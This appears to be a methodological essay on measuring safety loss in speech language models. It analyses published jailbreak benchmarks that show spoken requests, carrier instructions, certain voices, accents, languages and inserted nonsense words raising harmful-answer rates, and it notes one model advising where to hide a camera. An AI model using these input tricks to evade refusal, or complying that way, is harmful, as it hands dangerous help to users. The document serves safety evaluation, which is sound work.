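| | Qwen-7B-Chat, typed | Speech model, typed | Speech model, spoken | Adaptation effect | Speech-input effect | Total |
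|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio | 21.81 | 44.00 | 77.24 | 22.19 | 33.24 | 55.43 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 21.81 | 28.48 | 56.67 | 6.67 | 28.19 | 34.86 |
| Average | 21.81 | 36.24 | 66.96 | 14.43 | 30.72 | 45.15 |

Yang and colleagues give the three rates for each model, and the averages and differences here are calculated from their table. The average total change matches their figure of 45.15, so that figure is the change in percentage points from typed questions on the text model to spoken questions on the speech models.

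About two-thirds of the drop, 30.72 points, appears when the same speech model switches from typed to spoken questions. The other 14.43 points appear on typed questions. The switch to speech therefore deserves more attention than the loss of refusal on text in explaining the total drop.

Even the 14.43 points do not isolate the effect of adaptation, because the models were probably adapted from a close relative of Qwen-7B-Chat rather than from Qwen-7B-Chat itself. The 30.72-point speech-input effect does not depend on the choice of backbone.

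#### Counting questions or attempts

The proportions also depend on the measure. Yang and colleagues report the share of individual attempts that produced a harmful answer. On that measure, the total safety loss averages 35.29 points, with 8.12 from the adaptation effect and 27.17 from the speech-input effect. The adaptation effect is 23 percent of the total, compared with 32 percent when counting questions instead of attempts.

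The difference arises because, over five attempts, an increase in the chance of a harmful answer per attempt has more effect when that chance is low. If a question has a 10 percent chance of a harmful answer on each attempt, the chance of at least one in five is about 41 percent. At 20 percent per attempt it is 67 percent, a rise of 26 points. Going from 50 to 60 percent per attempt adds only 2 points, from 97 to 99. Low rates are more common on typed questions, so counting questions with at least one harmful answer tends to enlarge the adaptation effect relative to the speech-input effect.

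For SALMONN-13B, the choice even reverses the sign. Counting questions, Vicuna scored 76.38 percent on the framed text, SALMONN 70.29 percent on the same text and 75.33 percent on speech. This makes the adaptation effect −6.09 points, the speech-input effect 5.04 and the total −1.05, which looks like almost no change. Counting attempts, the rates are 61.77, 62.57 and 68.76 percent, and the adaptation effect becomes +0.80. SALMONN gave slightly more harmful answers to typed questions than Vicuna did, but concentrated them on fewer questions. (It also gives many irrelevant answers, which makes a low rate hard to interpret.)

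The share of attempts is the better measure for dividing the safety loss, because a ten-point change in the chance of a harmful answer counts the same anywhere on the scale and the result does not depend on how many times the evaluator asked. The share of questions is still useful as a separate estimate of what a persistent user could get.

The published data don't always let us divide the safety loss. Gemini-1.5-Pro gave a harmful answer to 0.38 percent of the framed typed questions and 1.81 percent of the spoken ones, a speech-input effect of 1.43 points. We can't calculate an adaptation effect because it has no public backbone. Yang and colleagues' breakdown by type of harm covers only the spoken questions. Qwen2-Audio's rates range from 33.33 percent on adult content to 80.67 percent on malware, but without typed rates for each category, we can't tell whether spoken input has a larger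 effect for malware than for adult content.

### How the carrier instruction changes the result

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues also played the questions to Qwen2-Audio with no accompanying text. Qwen2-Audio then gave at least one harmful answer to 25.43 percent of the questions, less than half the 56.67 percent with the carrier instruction. The natural typed comparison is the plain question without a frame, which produced 20.95 percent for Qwen2-Audio and 8.10 percent for Qwen-7B-Chat. Both divisions for Qwen2-Audio are again arithmetic on the published rates:

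| | Qwen-7B-Chat, typed | Qwen2-Audio, typed | Qwen2-Audio, spoken | Adaptation effect | Speech-input effect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the instruction | 21.81 | 28.48 | 56.67 | 6.67 | 28.19 | 34.86 |
| Without it | 8.10 | 20.95 | 25.43 | 12.85 | 4.48 | 17.33 |

The adaptation effect accounts for 19 percent of the total safety loss with the typed one-sentence instruction and 74 percent without it. The same model, tested on the same 350 questions, can therefore appear to have mainly trouble with speech if the instruction is included, or mainly damaged refusal if it is left out.

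The change in the speech-input effect is the more reliable part of this reversal because it appears on both measures. Per attempt, that effect is about five times as large with the instruction (17.18 points) as without it (3.47 points). The adaptation effect hardly changes per attempt, at 3.84 points with the instruction and 4.42 without it, so much of its apparent change comes from counting questions rather than attempts.

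The typed frame raised Qwen2-Audio's share of questions with a harmful answer by 7.53 points, while the instruction raised it by 31.24 points on spoken questions. If asking for "detailed steps" simply made the model more compliant, one might expect the two increases to be similar.

One possible explanation is that the instruction splits the request in two. The typed part asks for detailed steps and contains nothing harmful, while the harmful part is only spoken. A model whose safety training focused on text might react mainly to the typed part. In the typed frame, the harmful words are written next to the instruction, so that training should apply to them.

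The instruction may also change how the model interprets its task. In their report on Qwen2-Audio, Chu and colleagues describe a voice chat mode, in which the user talks to the model without any text, and an audio analysis mode, in which the user supplies a recording with a spoken or written instruction about it. They trained the two modes together and use no system prompt to switch between them, so the model has to infer what the user wants from the input. A typed sentence about "the question in the audio" could therefore lead the model to treat a harmful question as material to analyse, when it might have refused the same question in voice chat.

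A third possibility is a difference in the chat template. Qwen's page for the released model has example code for both modes. The audio-analysis example starts with the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant." and the voice-chat example has no system prompt. An evaluator who copied the two examples might change the system prompt along with the carrier instruction, although some software adds a default system prompt when the user omits one. As with the typed runs, printing the tokens that reach the model would show whether the templates differed.

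The published rates can't separate these explanations, but a few more runs could. The evaluator could keep the template fixed and test the spoken questions with no instruction, with a neutral one such as "answer the question in the audio", and with the request for detailed steps. If the neutral instruction also produces many harmful answers, the presence of typed text probably matters more than the request for steps. The evaluator could then record the instruction as part of the clip to test whether it has to be typed. If the harmful-response rate stays high when the whole prompt is spoken, splitting the request between text and sound can't be the main cause.

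Any instruction given with a spoken clip should also be given with the typed question. Otherwise, the effect of speech input looks too large. For Qwen-Audio, comparing plain typed questions (19.71 percent) with clips and their carrier instruction (77.24 percent) gives an effect of 57.53 points. When the typed questions include the instruction too, the effect is 33.24 points, so the other 24.29 points come from the instruction, not from sound.

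The typed and spoken prompts in Yang and colleagues' experiment match closely but not perfectly. The typed frame refers to audio that isn't there and introduces the question as a quotation, whereas the spoken version presents the question directly as audio. It would be difficult to write typed and spoken prompts that differ only in sound. A test without a carrier instruction comes closest, and it best represents a user who simply talks to an assistant. Tests with an instruction are more relevant to an application that adds typed text to every recording. If an evaluator can run both, it is better to report the results separately than to average them, because the average would describe neither kind of use.

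### The missing test

With two models and two forms of input, a complete experiment would have four rates. This one has three:

| | Typed | Spoken |
|---|---|---|
| Backbone | *H*(backbone, typed) | does not exist |
| Adapted model | *H*(adapted, typed) | *H*(adapted, spoken) |

The backbone has no audio encoder or projector, so it can't process spoken prompts. If *H*(backbone, spoken) did exist, the evaluator could subtract the effect of speech on the backbone from its effect on the adapted model. The difference would show whether the training had made spoken requests more dangerous than typed ones. Without this fourth rate, any such damage counts as part of the speech-input effect.

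Suppose a backbone answers 5 percent of typed requests harmfully, and two models adapted from it both answer 8 percent of typed requests and 40 percent of spoken requests harmfully. Both models have an adaptation effect of 3 points and a speech-input effect of 32 points. In one, the backbone's weights are almost unchanged, but the projector turns speech into vectors that the safety training never covered. In the other, training altered the weights so that refusal fails on audio but still works on text. The two models would need different repairs, and the three rates don't show the developer which one to try.

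The *Granite-speech* model's added weights are inactive on typed prompts, so any damage they did to refusal would be counted entirely as an effect of spoken input.

Training may account for more of the 45-point drop than the 14.43 points visible on typed questions, because some of the other 30.72 may come from changed weights that matter only for speech. Yang and colleagues suspect that the training conflicts with the backbone's safeguards. They could be right about that portion, but their typed and spoken rates aren't enough to confirm it.

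If the backbone is fully frozen, with no weights changed or added, an effect of speech input must come from the encoder, the projector, or the way the backbone responds to the vectors they produce. Training may still have played a part, since speech adaptation usually creates the projector. The effect is due to input only in the sense that it disappears when the user types.

Testing the backbone on transcripts cannot supply the missing rate, because the backbone still receives text. The evaluator needs an earlier version of the model that already accepts speech, so that they can run the same clips before and after the training in question, as Roh and colleagues did.

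## Choosing voices for the spoken prompts

A request has one typed form but any number of spoken ones. Speakers differ in accent, pitch and pace, and two TTS systems can read the same sentence quite differently. Each voice *v* therefore has its own speech-input effect:

speech-input effect for voice *v* = *H*(adapted, spoken by *v*) − *H*(adapted, typed)

The rate of harmful answers to typed prompts is the same for every voice, so if the rate for spoken prompts is 8 percentage points higher with one voice than with another, the speech-input effect is also 8 points larger for that voice.

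In *JALMBench*, Qwen2-Audio answered 6.9 percent of requests harmfully when they were typed, and 7.3 percent when Google's TTS system read them in its default American voice. With a male American voice from the same system, the rate was 15.4 percent. An evaluator who tested only the default voice would find that speech in that voice made almost no difference, while one who tested only the male voice would find that it more than doubled the rate of harmful answers.

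### Two ways a voice can matter

A voice may make the words harder to recognise, for instance if its accent is unfamiliar. TTS systems can also cause problems. In *Audio Jailbreak*, Song, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note that Google's software spelled out some garbled words in their prompts instead of reading them.

The voice may also change how the model responds to words it recognised correctly. The audio encoder's vectors can carry pitch, pace and emotion as well as words, so two clear readings of the same sentence may reach the backbone as different inputs. Yu, Jin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Now You Hear Me* that speech models treat such cues as signs of the speaker's intent. Some voices may also be closer to the recordings used in speech adaptation, and refusal may work better for those voices.

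The direction of the change doesn't show which of these happened, since speech recognition errors can raise or lower the harmful-response rate. To tell the two apart, an evaluator has to check how accurately the model recognized the words in each voice, for example by measuring word error rates.

### JALMBench's voice tests

The developers of *JALMBench* started with 246 harmful requests, averaging about 12 words, and Google's default American voice. They then changed one feature at a time:

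- Google's system read the requests with British, Indian and Australian accents, and in a male and a female American voice.
- Three other TTS systems (F5-TTS, MMS-TTS and SpeechT5) read them in American English.
- Six people each recorded all 246 requests. They were a man and a woman from each of three groups: Chinese, Indian and white American.

Averaged over 12 speech models, the harmful-response rate was 22.1 percent for the default voice and ranged only from 21.5 percent for the human speakers to 24.5 percent for the Indian accent. The paper concludes that these variations have minimal effect, but also reports that non-American accents tend to raise the rate.

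Individual models varied much more. Subtracting each typed rate from the spoken rates gives these speech-input effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Typed rate (%) | Default | Male | Female | British | Indian | Australian | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 6.9 | 0.4 | 8.5 | 8.5 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 4.5 | 0.3 |
| SALMONN | 38.2 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −19.1 | −2.4 | −3.6 | −4.7 |
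| Spirit LM | 56.1 | −28.9 | −27.2 | −27.2 | −16.3 | −17.5 | −15.9 | −29.2 |
| LLaMA-Omni | 9.6 | 49.3 | 51.4 | 49.3 | 49.3 | 55.4 | 58.4 | 47.9 |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 0.8 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.9 | 2.5 | 2.4 |

(The typed prompts for SALMONN, LLaMA-Omni and GPT-4o-Audio came with one second of silence, because the developers had to give these models a clip.)

The 12 models gave harmful answers at the same average rate, 22.1 percent, with the British voice as with the default voice, because large changes in individual models cancel out. When the voice changed from default to British, SALMONN gave harmful answers to about 48 fewer of the 246 requests, and Spirit LM to about 31 more. The average is useful for questions about speech models in general, but an evaluator testing one model needs to know how much that model's results vary between voices.

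Some of these differences probably have little to do with the feature the developers meant to vary. Qwen2-Audio's rate doubled for both the male and female voices, so gender can't be the cause. The two voices may differ from the default voice in some other way, such as the method of synthesis.

Spirit LM's rise in harmful answers to accented voices is also ambiguous. The model seems to handle speech poorly, so it may simply have understood those voices better. SALMONN may have found the British voice harder to understand or refused it more often. The published results don't include word error rates by voice, so they can't settle either case.

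Changing the TTS system made less difference. SpeechT5 raised Spirit LM's rate by 6.8 points, but no other model's rate differed from its default by more than 2.4 points with any of the three systems. All three systems read in American English, and all the accents came from Google, so we can't tell whether an Indian accent from another system would have the same effect.

The close match between the human average and the default voice is good evidence that synthetic speech was not badly misleading for these models as a group, but it reveals little about individual speakers. Qwen2-Audio's human average of 7.2 percent could mean that all six speakers had rates of about 7 percent, or that five had rates of 5 percent and the sixth had 18.

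The numbers may also not be fully repeatable. For GLM-4-Voice, *JALMBench* gives a default-voice rate of 26.4 percent in the voice tests and 19.5 percent in the main results, though the voice is supposedly the same. The speech-input effect is 7.7 points with the first figure and 0.8 with the second. This 6.9-point discrepancy is larger than most of the differences between voices.

### Two kinds of accented speech

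Evaluators use "accent" to describe very different kinds of recordings. Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2025) compared two kinds in *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs*, an earlier paper by the team behind the fine-tuning experiments on Kimi-Audio. The first kind used TTS voices trained on accented English from Australia, Singapore, South Africa, the Philippines, Kenya and Nigeria. The second used voices built for another language, such as Japanese or Arabic, to read English. Each voice read 400 AdvBench instructions to five speech models.

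Average harmful-response rates ranged from 2.10 to 3.15 percent with the accented-English voices. With the foreign-language voices, they ranged from 2.78 percent (Chinese) to 19.33 percent (Japanese). Qwen2-Audio gave harmful answers to 33.16 percent of the requests read by the Japanese voices, compared with at most 4.50 percent for any accented-English voice.

These results don't show that speech models are less safe for Japanese people who speak English. A Japanese TTS voice approximates English with sounds learned from Japanese, and it may distort words in ways no human speaker would. Roh and colleagues give word error rates only for clips they had altered in other ways, so mishearing remains a possible explanation. Testing safety for Japanese speakers of English would require recordings of real speakers.

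### Speaking style

To test the effect of tone alone, an evaluator can have one TTS system read the same requests in two styles. Yu and colleagues did this with plain requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of harmful prompts, using OpenAI's GPT-4o mini TTS. GPT-4o Realtime gave harmful answers to 1.0 percent of the requests read in a neutral voice and 1.6 percent of those read in an urgent one. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rates were 4.3 and 5.6 percent.

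This is thin evidence for the paper's claim that delivery alone can weaken refusal, though the claim may be true. Yu and colleagues list 300 JailbreakBench inputs, so the differences come to about two requests for GPT-4o and four for Gemini. Even if those four were the only Gemini replies that changed, all four would change in the same direction by chance one time in eight.

The urgent style was also faster and had a clipped rhythm, which could have affected recognition. Because this comparison has no typed version, it measures the difference between two ways of speaking, not the effect of replacing typed input with either one.

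### Changing the language changes the typed baseline too

A new language requires a new typed prompt, but a new accent does not. Even when the user types, a model may refuse less reliably in German than in English, for reasons unrelated to sound.

*JALMBench* translated its requests into nine languages and used Google's system to read them aloud. The average rate was 22.1 percent in English and lower in the other languages, ranging from 6.5 percent in Russian to 18.9 percent in Chinese. The paper suggests that the rates were lower because the models had little training in those languages. For some models the rate rose instead. Qwen2-Audio's went from 7.3 percent in English to 27.2 percent in Portuguese. Without rates for typed requests in each language, we can't say how much of any change came from speech.

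Roh and colleagues do provide those typed rates. They translated all 520 AdvBench instructions into five languages and gave the same five models both versions. The last column here is the spoken rate minus the typed rate:

| Language | Typed (%) | Spoken (%) | Speech-input effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 2.38 | 2.02 | −0.36 |
| French | 3.53 | 4.79 | 1.26 |
| Spanish | 3.15 | 5.44 | 2.29 |
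| German | 3.92 | 12.31 | 8.39 |
| Italian | 4.07 | 6.54 | 2.47 |
| Portuguese | 6.13 | 6.29 | 0.16 |

The typed baseline has to be in the same language as the spoken prompts. For Portuguese, subtracting the typed English rate from the spoken Portuguese rate would give an effect of 3.91 points, but almost all of that difference is already present when the user types in Portuguese.

German is the clear exception. All five models gave more harmful answers to spoken German than to typed German, by 4.43 to 16.25 points. General trouble with spoken German does not seem enough to explain this, because on a separate set of harmless spoken questions, the models answered 63.2 percent correctly in German, about the same as in Portuguese (62.2 percent) and better than in French (58.0 percent).

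The German voices are another possible explanation. Roh and colleagues used two voices for each language, so the German and French prompts differed in speakers as well as language. The 8.39 points come from only two German voices, and a third might give a different result. An evaluator could test this by adding German voices or by having bilingual speakers record the requests in both languages. To report an adaptation effect for German, the evaluator would also need to give the backbone the typed German prompts.

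### Having every voice read every request

In a crossed design, every voice reads every request. Since the requests are identical, a difference between two voices can't come from one of them having had the more dangerous questions. A reasonable procedure is:

1. Choose voices from several TTS systems, and include each accent and gender in more than one system. This separates the effect of an accent from that of the software.
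2. Have every voice read the full set of requests, with the same carrier instruction, loudness and audio format.
3. Ask several people to record a subset of the requests, drawn at random from each category of harm. Compare their results with those of the synthetic voices on the same subset.
4. Calculate the speech-input effect for each voice, then for all the voices together, and report both.
5. Publish the clips, along with the name of each voice, the software version and the settings.

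The human subset can be small if it only needs to catch a large mismatch with synthetic speech. With 50 requests per speaker, each changed answer moves that speaker's rate by 2 percentage points, so small differences will mean little. Results for each speaker are more useful than a single average.

Publishing the clips matters because a company can update an online TTS system, after which the same settings may produce different audio. An evaluator who uses human speakers and wants others to be able to repeat the test should ask the speakers for permission to publish before recording them. *JALMBench* does not release its human recordings, although the speakers gave informed consent.

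#### Treating voices as a sample

Most evaluators want results that also apply to voices they didn't test. Voice is then a random factor, meaning that the tested voices are a sample from a larger population and the choice of sample adds uncertainty. If the rates for individual voices have a standard deviation of σ, sampling *V* voices contributes a standard error of about σ/√*V* to the pooled rate.

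The nine synthetic English voices in *JALMBench* can illustrate this. Qwen2-Audio's average rate across them is 10.1 percent, with a standard deviation of 3.4 points. Subtracting the typed rate gives a pooled speech-input effect of 3.2 points, and the choice of voices contributes a standard error of about 3.4/√9, or 1.1 points. With only one voice, it would be 3.4 points, larger than the effect itself. (These figures are rough. Six of the nine voices came from Google, and the developers didn't draw them at random. Some of the spread is also chance variation in the answers.)

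Adding requests makes the rate for each voice more precise, but only adding voices can make the sample of voices more representative. The number of replies grows quickly, though. Nine voices, 350 requests and five attempts at each request already produce 15,750 replies for a single model.

### Giving each request one random voice

A cheaper layout is to draw a voice at random for each request. Song and colleagues built a benchmark that would suit this approach, with 1,495 prompts and 118 Google voices across British, Australian, American and Indian English. They used many voices to avoid bias from any single one. (Their prompts are deliberate attempts to get round refusal, so their harmful-response rates are not comparable with those above.)

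If each prompt had one randomly chosen voice, each voice would read about 13 prompts. At a harmful-response rate of 20 percent, the standard error for a single voice would be about 11 percentage points, too large to be of much use. Each voice would also read different requests, so a high rate might come from the voice or from the requests. Accents would be easier to compare, since an even split would give each of the four about 370 prompts.

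However, this layout can be better than a crossed one for estimating the average over all voices. If the standard deviation between voices is 3.4 points, as in the Qwen2-Audio example, the choice of voices would contribute a standard error of about 0.3 points with 118 voices and 1.1 points with nine. The comparison between spoken and typed input is still fair because each request has its own typed version. Voices have to be assigned to requests at random, because if one voice read all the requests about malware, its rate would also reflect the topic.

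A model can still respond harmfully to some voices much more often than it does on average. Suppose it answers 5 percent of requests harmfully for nine voices in ten and 55 percent for the rest. Its average is 10 percent, the same as if the rate were 10 percent for every voice. A crossed design would reveal the difference if it included one of the high-rate voices, but a random sample of nine voices would include none of them about 39 percent of the time.

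An evaluator with enough resources should therefore combine the two layouts, presenting each request in every voice from a small core set and once more in a voice drawn from a large pool. In the example, if the core set missed the bad voices, it would average 5 percent while the pool averaged about 10, and that gap would suggest that the core set was not representative.

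## Checking that the model heard the request and recognised the harm

To find out what lies behind a speech-input effect, an evaluator can run three checks on the clips, each in a fresh conversation so that it can't influence the main test:

1. Run an external speech recogniser on every clip and compare the transcript with the typed request. A bad transcript may mean that the clip is faulty.
2. Play the clip to the adapted model and ask it to repeat or paraphrase the request without answering it. A wrong repetition suggests that the model misheard.
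3. Play the clip again and ask whether the request is harmful. A model that says no has probably not recognised the harm. A model that says yes, but complied in the main test, can recognise the harm and still fail to refuse.

The order of these checks matters because a model can't repeat a word that the TTS system never pronounced, and its judgement of harm means little if it misheard the request.

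### Finding faulty clips with a speech recogniser

The standard way to compare a transcript with the original text is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) / words in the original text

*SpeechJBB* (Ceccatelli, Jeon and Adelani, 2026) used it to check harmful and harmless prompts read aloud by a TTS system in five languages. The rate ranged from 2.4 percent in Spanish to 7.2 percent in French. Native speakers also listened to every clip. For clips that mix two languages, where the measure is harder to interpret, *SpeechJBB* relied on the listeners and an automatic naturalness score.

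When a transcript is poor, listening to the clip usually shows whether the TTS system or the recogniser made the mistake. An evaluator can also synthesise a new version of an existing recording and see whether the recogniser does worse on it. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (Ivry and Watanabe, 2026) did this with 100 harmless dialogues, and the word error rate rose by at most 0.09 percentage points. But the original recordings were synthetic too, so the test doesn't show that the new clips were as clear as human speech.

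Even a perfect transcript only clears the clip, since the adapted model may still mishear it. (The evaluator can reuse the transcripts for the typed-transcript tests.)

### Why the average word error rate is a poor filter

Suppose the typed request is "What is the best way to steal a boat from the dock of a marina?" A transcript that drops all four articles has a word error rate of 27 percent, but the request keeps its meaning. A transcript that only changes "steal" to "seal" has a rate of 7 percent, but the request becomes a question about waterproofing. An evaluator who discarded every clip above 10 percent would keep only the clip whose meaning had changed.

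A better measure counts only the words that matter:

key-word recall = key words recovered / key words in the request

Before anyone plays the clips, annotators mark the key words, which are those whose loss would make the request harmless or change what it asks for. Here they are "steal" and "boat". The transcript without articles scores 2 out of 2, and the one about sealing a boat scores 1 out of 2. A clip should pass only if its transcript contains every key word, because an average over many clips would hide the lost words again. The scorer should accept other forms of a word, such as "stealing". Key-word recall ignores added words, so a transcript with a stray "not" would still pass. Someone should therefore also compare the transcript's overall meaning with that of the request.

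Error rates can also differ between types of harm. Ivry and Watanabe created 24,000 spoken dialogues, each with one unsafe turn, and transcribed those turns with a larger and a smaller version of Whisper. These are the word error rates, in percent:

| Category | Larger Whisper | Smaller Whisper |
|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.51 | 4.42 |
| Hate | 1.53 | 4.06 |
| Sexual content | 1.53 | 4.81 |
| Violence | 1.55 | 4.13 |
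| Dangerous activities | 1.80 | 4.82 |
| Deception | 1.80 | 5.13 |
| Self-harm | 2.83 | 7.25 |
| General unsafe content | 3.05 | 7.58 |

A fixed cut-off would therefore probably remove more requests about self-harm than about hate, and change the mix of harms in the test.

A safety score can change a lot even when transcripts contain few errors. Ivry and Watanabe asked Llama-3.1-8B to rate the safety of each dialogue from its text. They measured how much lower its average rating was for unsafe dialogues than for safe ones, using the severity level where this difference was smallest. With the original text, the difference was 0.457. With transcripts from the larger Whisper model, which got 1.95 percent of words wrong in the unsafe turns, it was 0.282. The smaller Whisper model made more than twice as many errors, but the difference was almost the same, at 0.288.

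Their explanation is that only a few words show the harm, and small errors can remove them. This is plausible but probably incomplete. Llama lost 38 percent of its sensitivity. For missing words alone to cause that, roughly 38 percent of the unsafe turns would have to lose their harmful meaning. At 1.95 errors per 100 words, the turns would have to be about 20 words long, and nearly every error would have to fall on the word that made the turn harmful. The transcripts may also have changed the layout of the turns, a possibility Ivry and Watanabe mention.

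Some of the damage from transcription can be repaired. In *AudioGuard*, Kang, Fang and Li (2026) built a safety filter that transcribes audio and passes the text to a classifier. They trained the classifier with and without text that they had turned into synthetic speech and transcribed back. Adding this text cut mistakes by 35 to 40 percent, raising accuracy from 0.902 to 0.936 on their main speech test and from 0.932 to 0.959 on a set of clips from the voice company ElevenLabs.

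Training can't restore a word missing from a transcript, so in those cases enough of the meaning must have survived for the classifier to use. But the classifier is separate from the speech model, so the result doesn't show that similar training would improve a speech model's own refusals.

### Asking the model to repeat the request

For this check, the evaluator plays the clip with an instruction such as "Repeat the request word for word and do not answer it", then scores the reply with the same key words. Giving the same instruction with the typed request shows whether the model can follow the instruction at all. Some models may refuse to repeat a harmful sentence, so the evaluator should count refusals separately from mishearing. The evaluator should also use harmless sentences in the same voice to estimate how well the model hears.

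A model can fail to transcribe speech that it partly understands. Ceccatelli and colleagues tested nine models on harmless recordings in five languages. SALMONN scored 3.8 percent on word-for-word transcription, but it chose the correct topic from seven options for 54.1 percent of recordings, nearly four times the rate expected from guessing. Voxtral scored 94.6 percent on transcription in English and 48.9 percent in German, but its topic accuracy was about 73 percent in both languages.

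These scores show that a transcription test alone can badly underrate what a model understands. They don't prove that the models heard every word, because recognising a topic takes only the gist. Asking for a paraphrase as well would help to identify models that understand more than their transcriptions suggest.

A model that transcribes a clip well may still fail to process it properly when answering. When Ceccatelli and colleagues gave harmful requests directly to Audio Flamingo 3, it described the audio instead of responding to the request. So they had it transcribe each clip first and then answer with the transcript available. This produced usable replies, but it also made the test partly a test of typed input, because the model had the harmful words as text.

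Putting the instruction after the clip makes the repetition more informative. Most backbones process a prompt from left to right, so later text can't change the activations already computed for the clip. If everything up to the end of the clip is the same in both tests, the model has the same activations for the speech whether it goes on to repeat the request or answer it, though it may use them differently.

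A model can also repeat a request fluently after missing some of its words, which hides the error. Ceccatelli and colleagues inserted invented words around the harmful terms in their prompts and tested whether the models could identify them. GPT-4o identified 1.9 percent of the invented words and replaced 96.8 percent with plausible words. A model that does this might also restore a harmful word that it barely heard, or substitute a harmless word that fits the sentence better.

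### Asking whether the request is harmful

In *Safety for Whom?*, Han, Jeon and colleagues (2026) ran a detailed version of this check on assistants of the kind built into smart glasses. They paired short first-person videos with 2,902 harmful spoken requests. They recorded whether each model refused, and also asked it what the user wanted to do and whether this could cause harm, to whom and how. They counted a request as understood only if the model identified both the action and the harm, and they counted any reply that withheld harmful help as a refusal.

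These are the results for four of the nine models, as percentages of all requests:

| Model | Understood, refused | Understood, complied | Not understood, refused | Not understood, complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 13.9 | 33.0 | 9.5 | 43.6 |
| VITA-1.5 | 4.3 | 9.4 | 21.7 | 64.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 35.1 | 35.6 | 7.2 | 22.1 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 72.9 | 9.9 | 11.2 | 6.0 |

Gemini 3 Flash complied with about half of the requests it understood. When a user asked about secretly recording someone, it correctly described the harm in one test and suggested places to hide the camera in the other. By contrast, most of VITA-1.5's refusals came without any sign that it understood the harm.

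Together, the nine models refused 50.2 percent of the requests they understood and 24.4 percent of the rest. Part of this gap arises because Muse Spark both understands and refuses far more requests than the other models. Averaging each model's two rates gives about 44 and 27 percent, so understanding is still associated with refusal, but less strongly.

Asking about the action and the harm separately also helps locate the failure. Qwen2.5-Omni-3B identified the action in 75.3 percent of requests but the harm in only 37.4 percent, so it often identified the action without recognising the harm. VITA-1.5 identified the action in only 33.7 percent. Speech may not be the cause, though, because many of the requests also depend on the video.

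To isolate the effect of speech, the evaluator has to ask the same question about the typed request. If a model calls 95 percent of typed requests harmful but only 70 percent of spoken ones, it recognises harm less reliably in speech. If it calls 95 percent harmful in both forms but refuses fewer spoken ones, the problem is more likely that it fails to refuse spoken requests it recognises as harmful.

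Asking whether a request is harmful draws attention to harm, so a "yes" shows that the model can recognise the harm when asked, not that it did so while responding in the main test. Internal activations from the main test can provide more direct evidence of whether it did. A model could also pass by calling everything harmful, so the evaluator needs harmless requests on similar topics as a control.

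### How mishearing can lower both rates

If a model mishears "steal a boat" as "seal a boat" and gives advice on waterproofing, it has neither refused nor given a harmful answer. Mishearing can therefore lower both the refusal rate and the rate of harmful answers. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) warns that such misunderstandings can make a model look safer than it is, and recommends checking comprehension first.

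Ceccatelli and colleagues' results for Voxtral fit this pattern. They sorted replies into refusals, harmful answers and deflections, which neither refuse nor address the request. When they increased the invented words from 10 to 30 percent of the prompt's length, refusals fell from 33.3 to 29.1 percent and harmful answers from 55.4 to 50.4 percent. Deflections rose from 11.3 to 20.5 percent, probably because the extra words made the requests harder to follow.

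SALMONN's results are harder to explain. Its harmful answers fell from 17.7 percent with no invented words to 9.1 percent at the highest level. Ceccatelli and colleagues suggest that the model understood less, citing a rise in deflections. But deflections rose only from 4.1 to 4.7 percent, while refusals rose from 78.1 to 85.9 percent.

SALMONN may have refused because it couldn't understand the request. It also declined 61.8 percent of harmless requests in a single language, so its refusals are weak evidence that it recognised harm. Empty replies may also have raised its refusal count, because the judge counted them as refusals. A repetition test on the same clips would help tell these explanations apart.

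Mishearing doesn't fully explain the harmful answers. Across the nine models, requests that mixed two languages other than English drew harmful answers 20.9 percent of the time, compared with 16.4 percent for requests in one language. The models complied with 55.7 percent of matching harmless requests in mixed languages and 70.9 percent of those in one language. Ceccatelli and colleagues argue that poor comprehension alone would have reduced harmful answers, so the increase must reflect weaker safety.

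This is convincing for requests that a model completely misunderstood, but less so for partial mishearing, where the model might miss the one word that would have triggered a refusal and still understand enough of the rest to give harmful help.

### Scoring only the requests that the model understood

Aloufi and colleagues score only the prompts that a model appears to have understood. They divide the responses into refusals, harmless answers that are not refusals, and unsafe answers, including those that come with a warning. The average shares were about 50, 40 and 10 percent for Phi-4-multimodal, and 46.21, 41.88 and 11.44 percent for Qwen2-Audio.

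The paper doesn't report how many prompts were dropped, but the percentages give a good indication. With 100 prompts per category, Phi-4's shares for animal abuse (30.93, 50.51 and 18.56 percent) match 30, 49 and 18 replies out of 97. Repeating this for all 14 categories suggests that about 1,340 of the 1,400 prompts remained for Phi-4 and about 1,269 for Qwen2-Audio. Assuming that no dropped reply was a refusal or a harmful answer, we can estimate the rates for all prompts:

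| Model | Refused, understood prompts (%) | Refused, all prompts (%) | Harmful, understood prompts (%) | Harmful, all prompts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-multimodal | 49.97 | 48.4 | 9.91 | 9.6 |
| Qwen2-Audio | 46.21 | 42.0 | 11.44 | 10.4 |

The filter raises both rates for both models, and it affects Qwen2-Audio more because that model lost more prompts. Phi-4 refuses 3.8 points more often than Qwen2-Audio on understood prompts and about 6.4 points more often on all prompts. The losses were uneven across categories. Qwen2-Audio appears to have lost 18 of the 100 hate speech prompts but only two about animal abuse.

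A more serious problem is how the filter decides whether a model understood the request. An automated judge accepts a reply if it relates to the question, "even if the answer refuses", so a stock "I'm sorry, I can't help with that" counts as understanding whether or not the model heard the request. When a model mishears a request, the judge should drop the reply if it answers a different question but keeps it if it refuses, which pushes the refusal rate up.

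A repetition test is a better basis for the filter because it doesn't use the reply from the main test.

### An invented example

Suppose an evaluator gives a model 200 harmful prompts, typed and spoken, and uses key words to check whether it can repeat each spoken one. All the numbers here are invented:

| Prompts | Number | Refused typed | Refused spoken | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 200 | 190 (95.0%) | 160 (80.0%) | 15.00 |
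| Heard correctly | 176 | 167 (94.9%) | 156 (88.6%) | 6.25 |
| Misheard | 24 | 23 (95.8%) | 4 (16.7%) | 79.17 |

The model refuses 30 fewer requests in speech than in text, a drop of 15 points. Misheard clips make up 12 percent of the prompts but account for 19 of the 30 lost refusals, or 9.5 points. The other 5.5 points come from requests that the model could repeat correctly.

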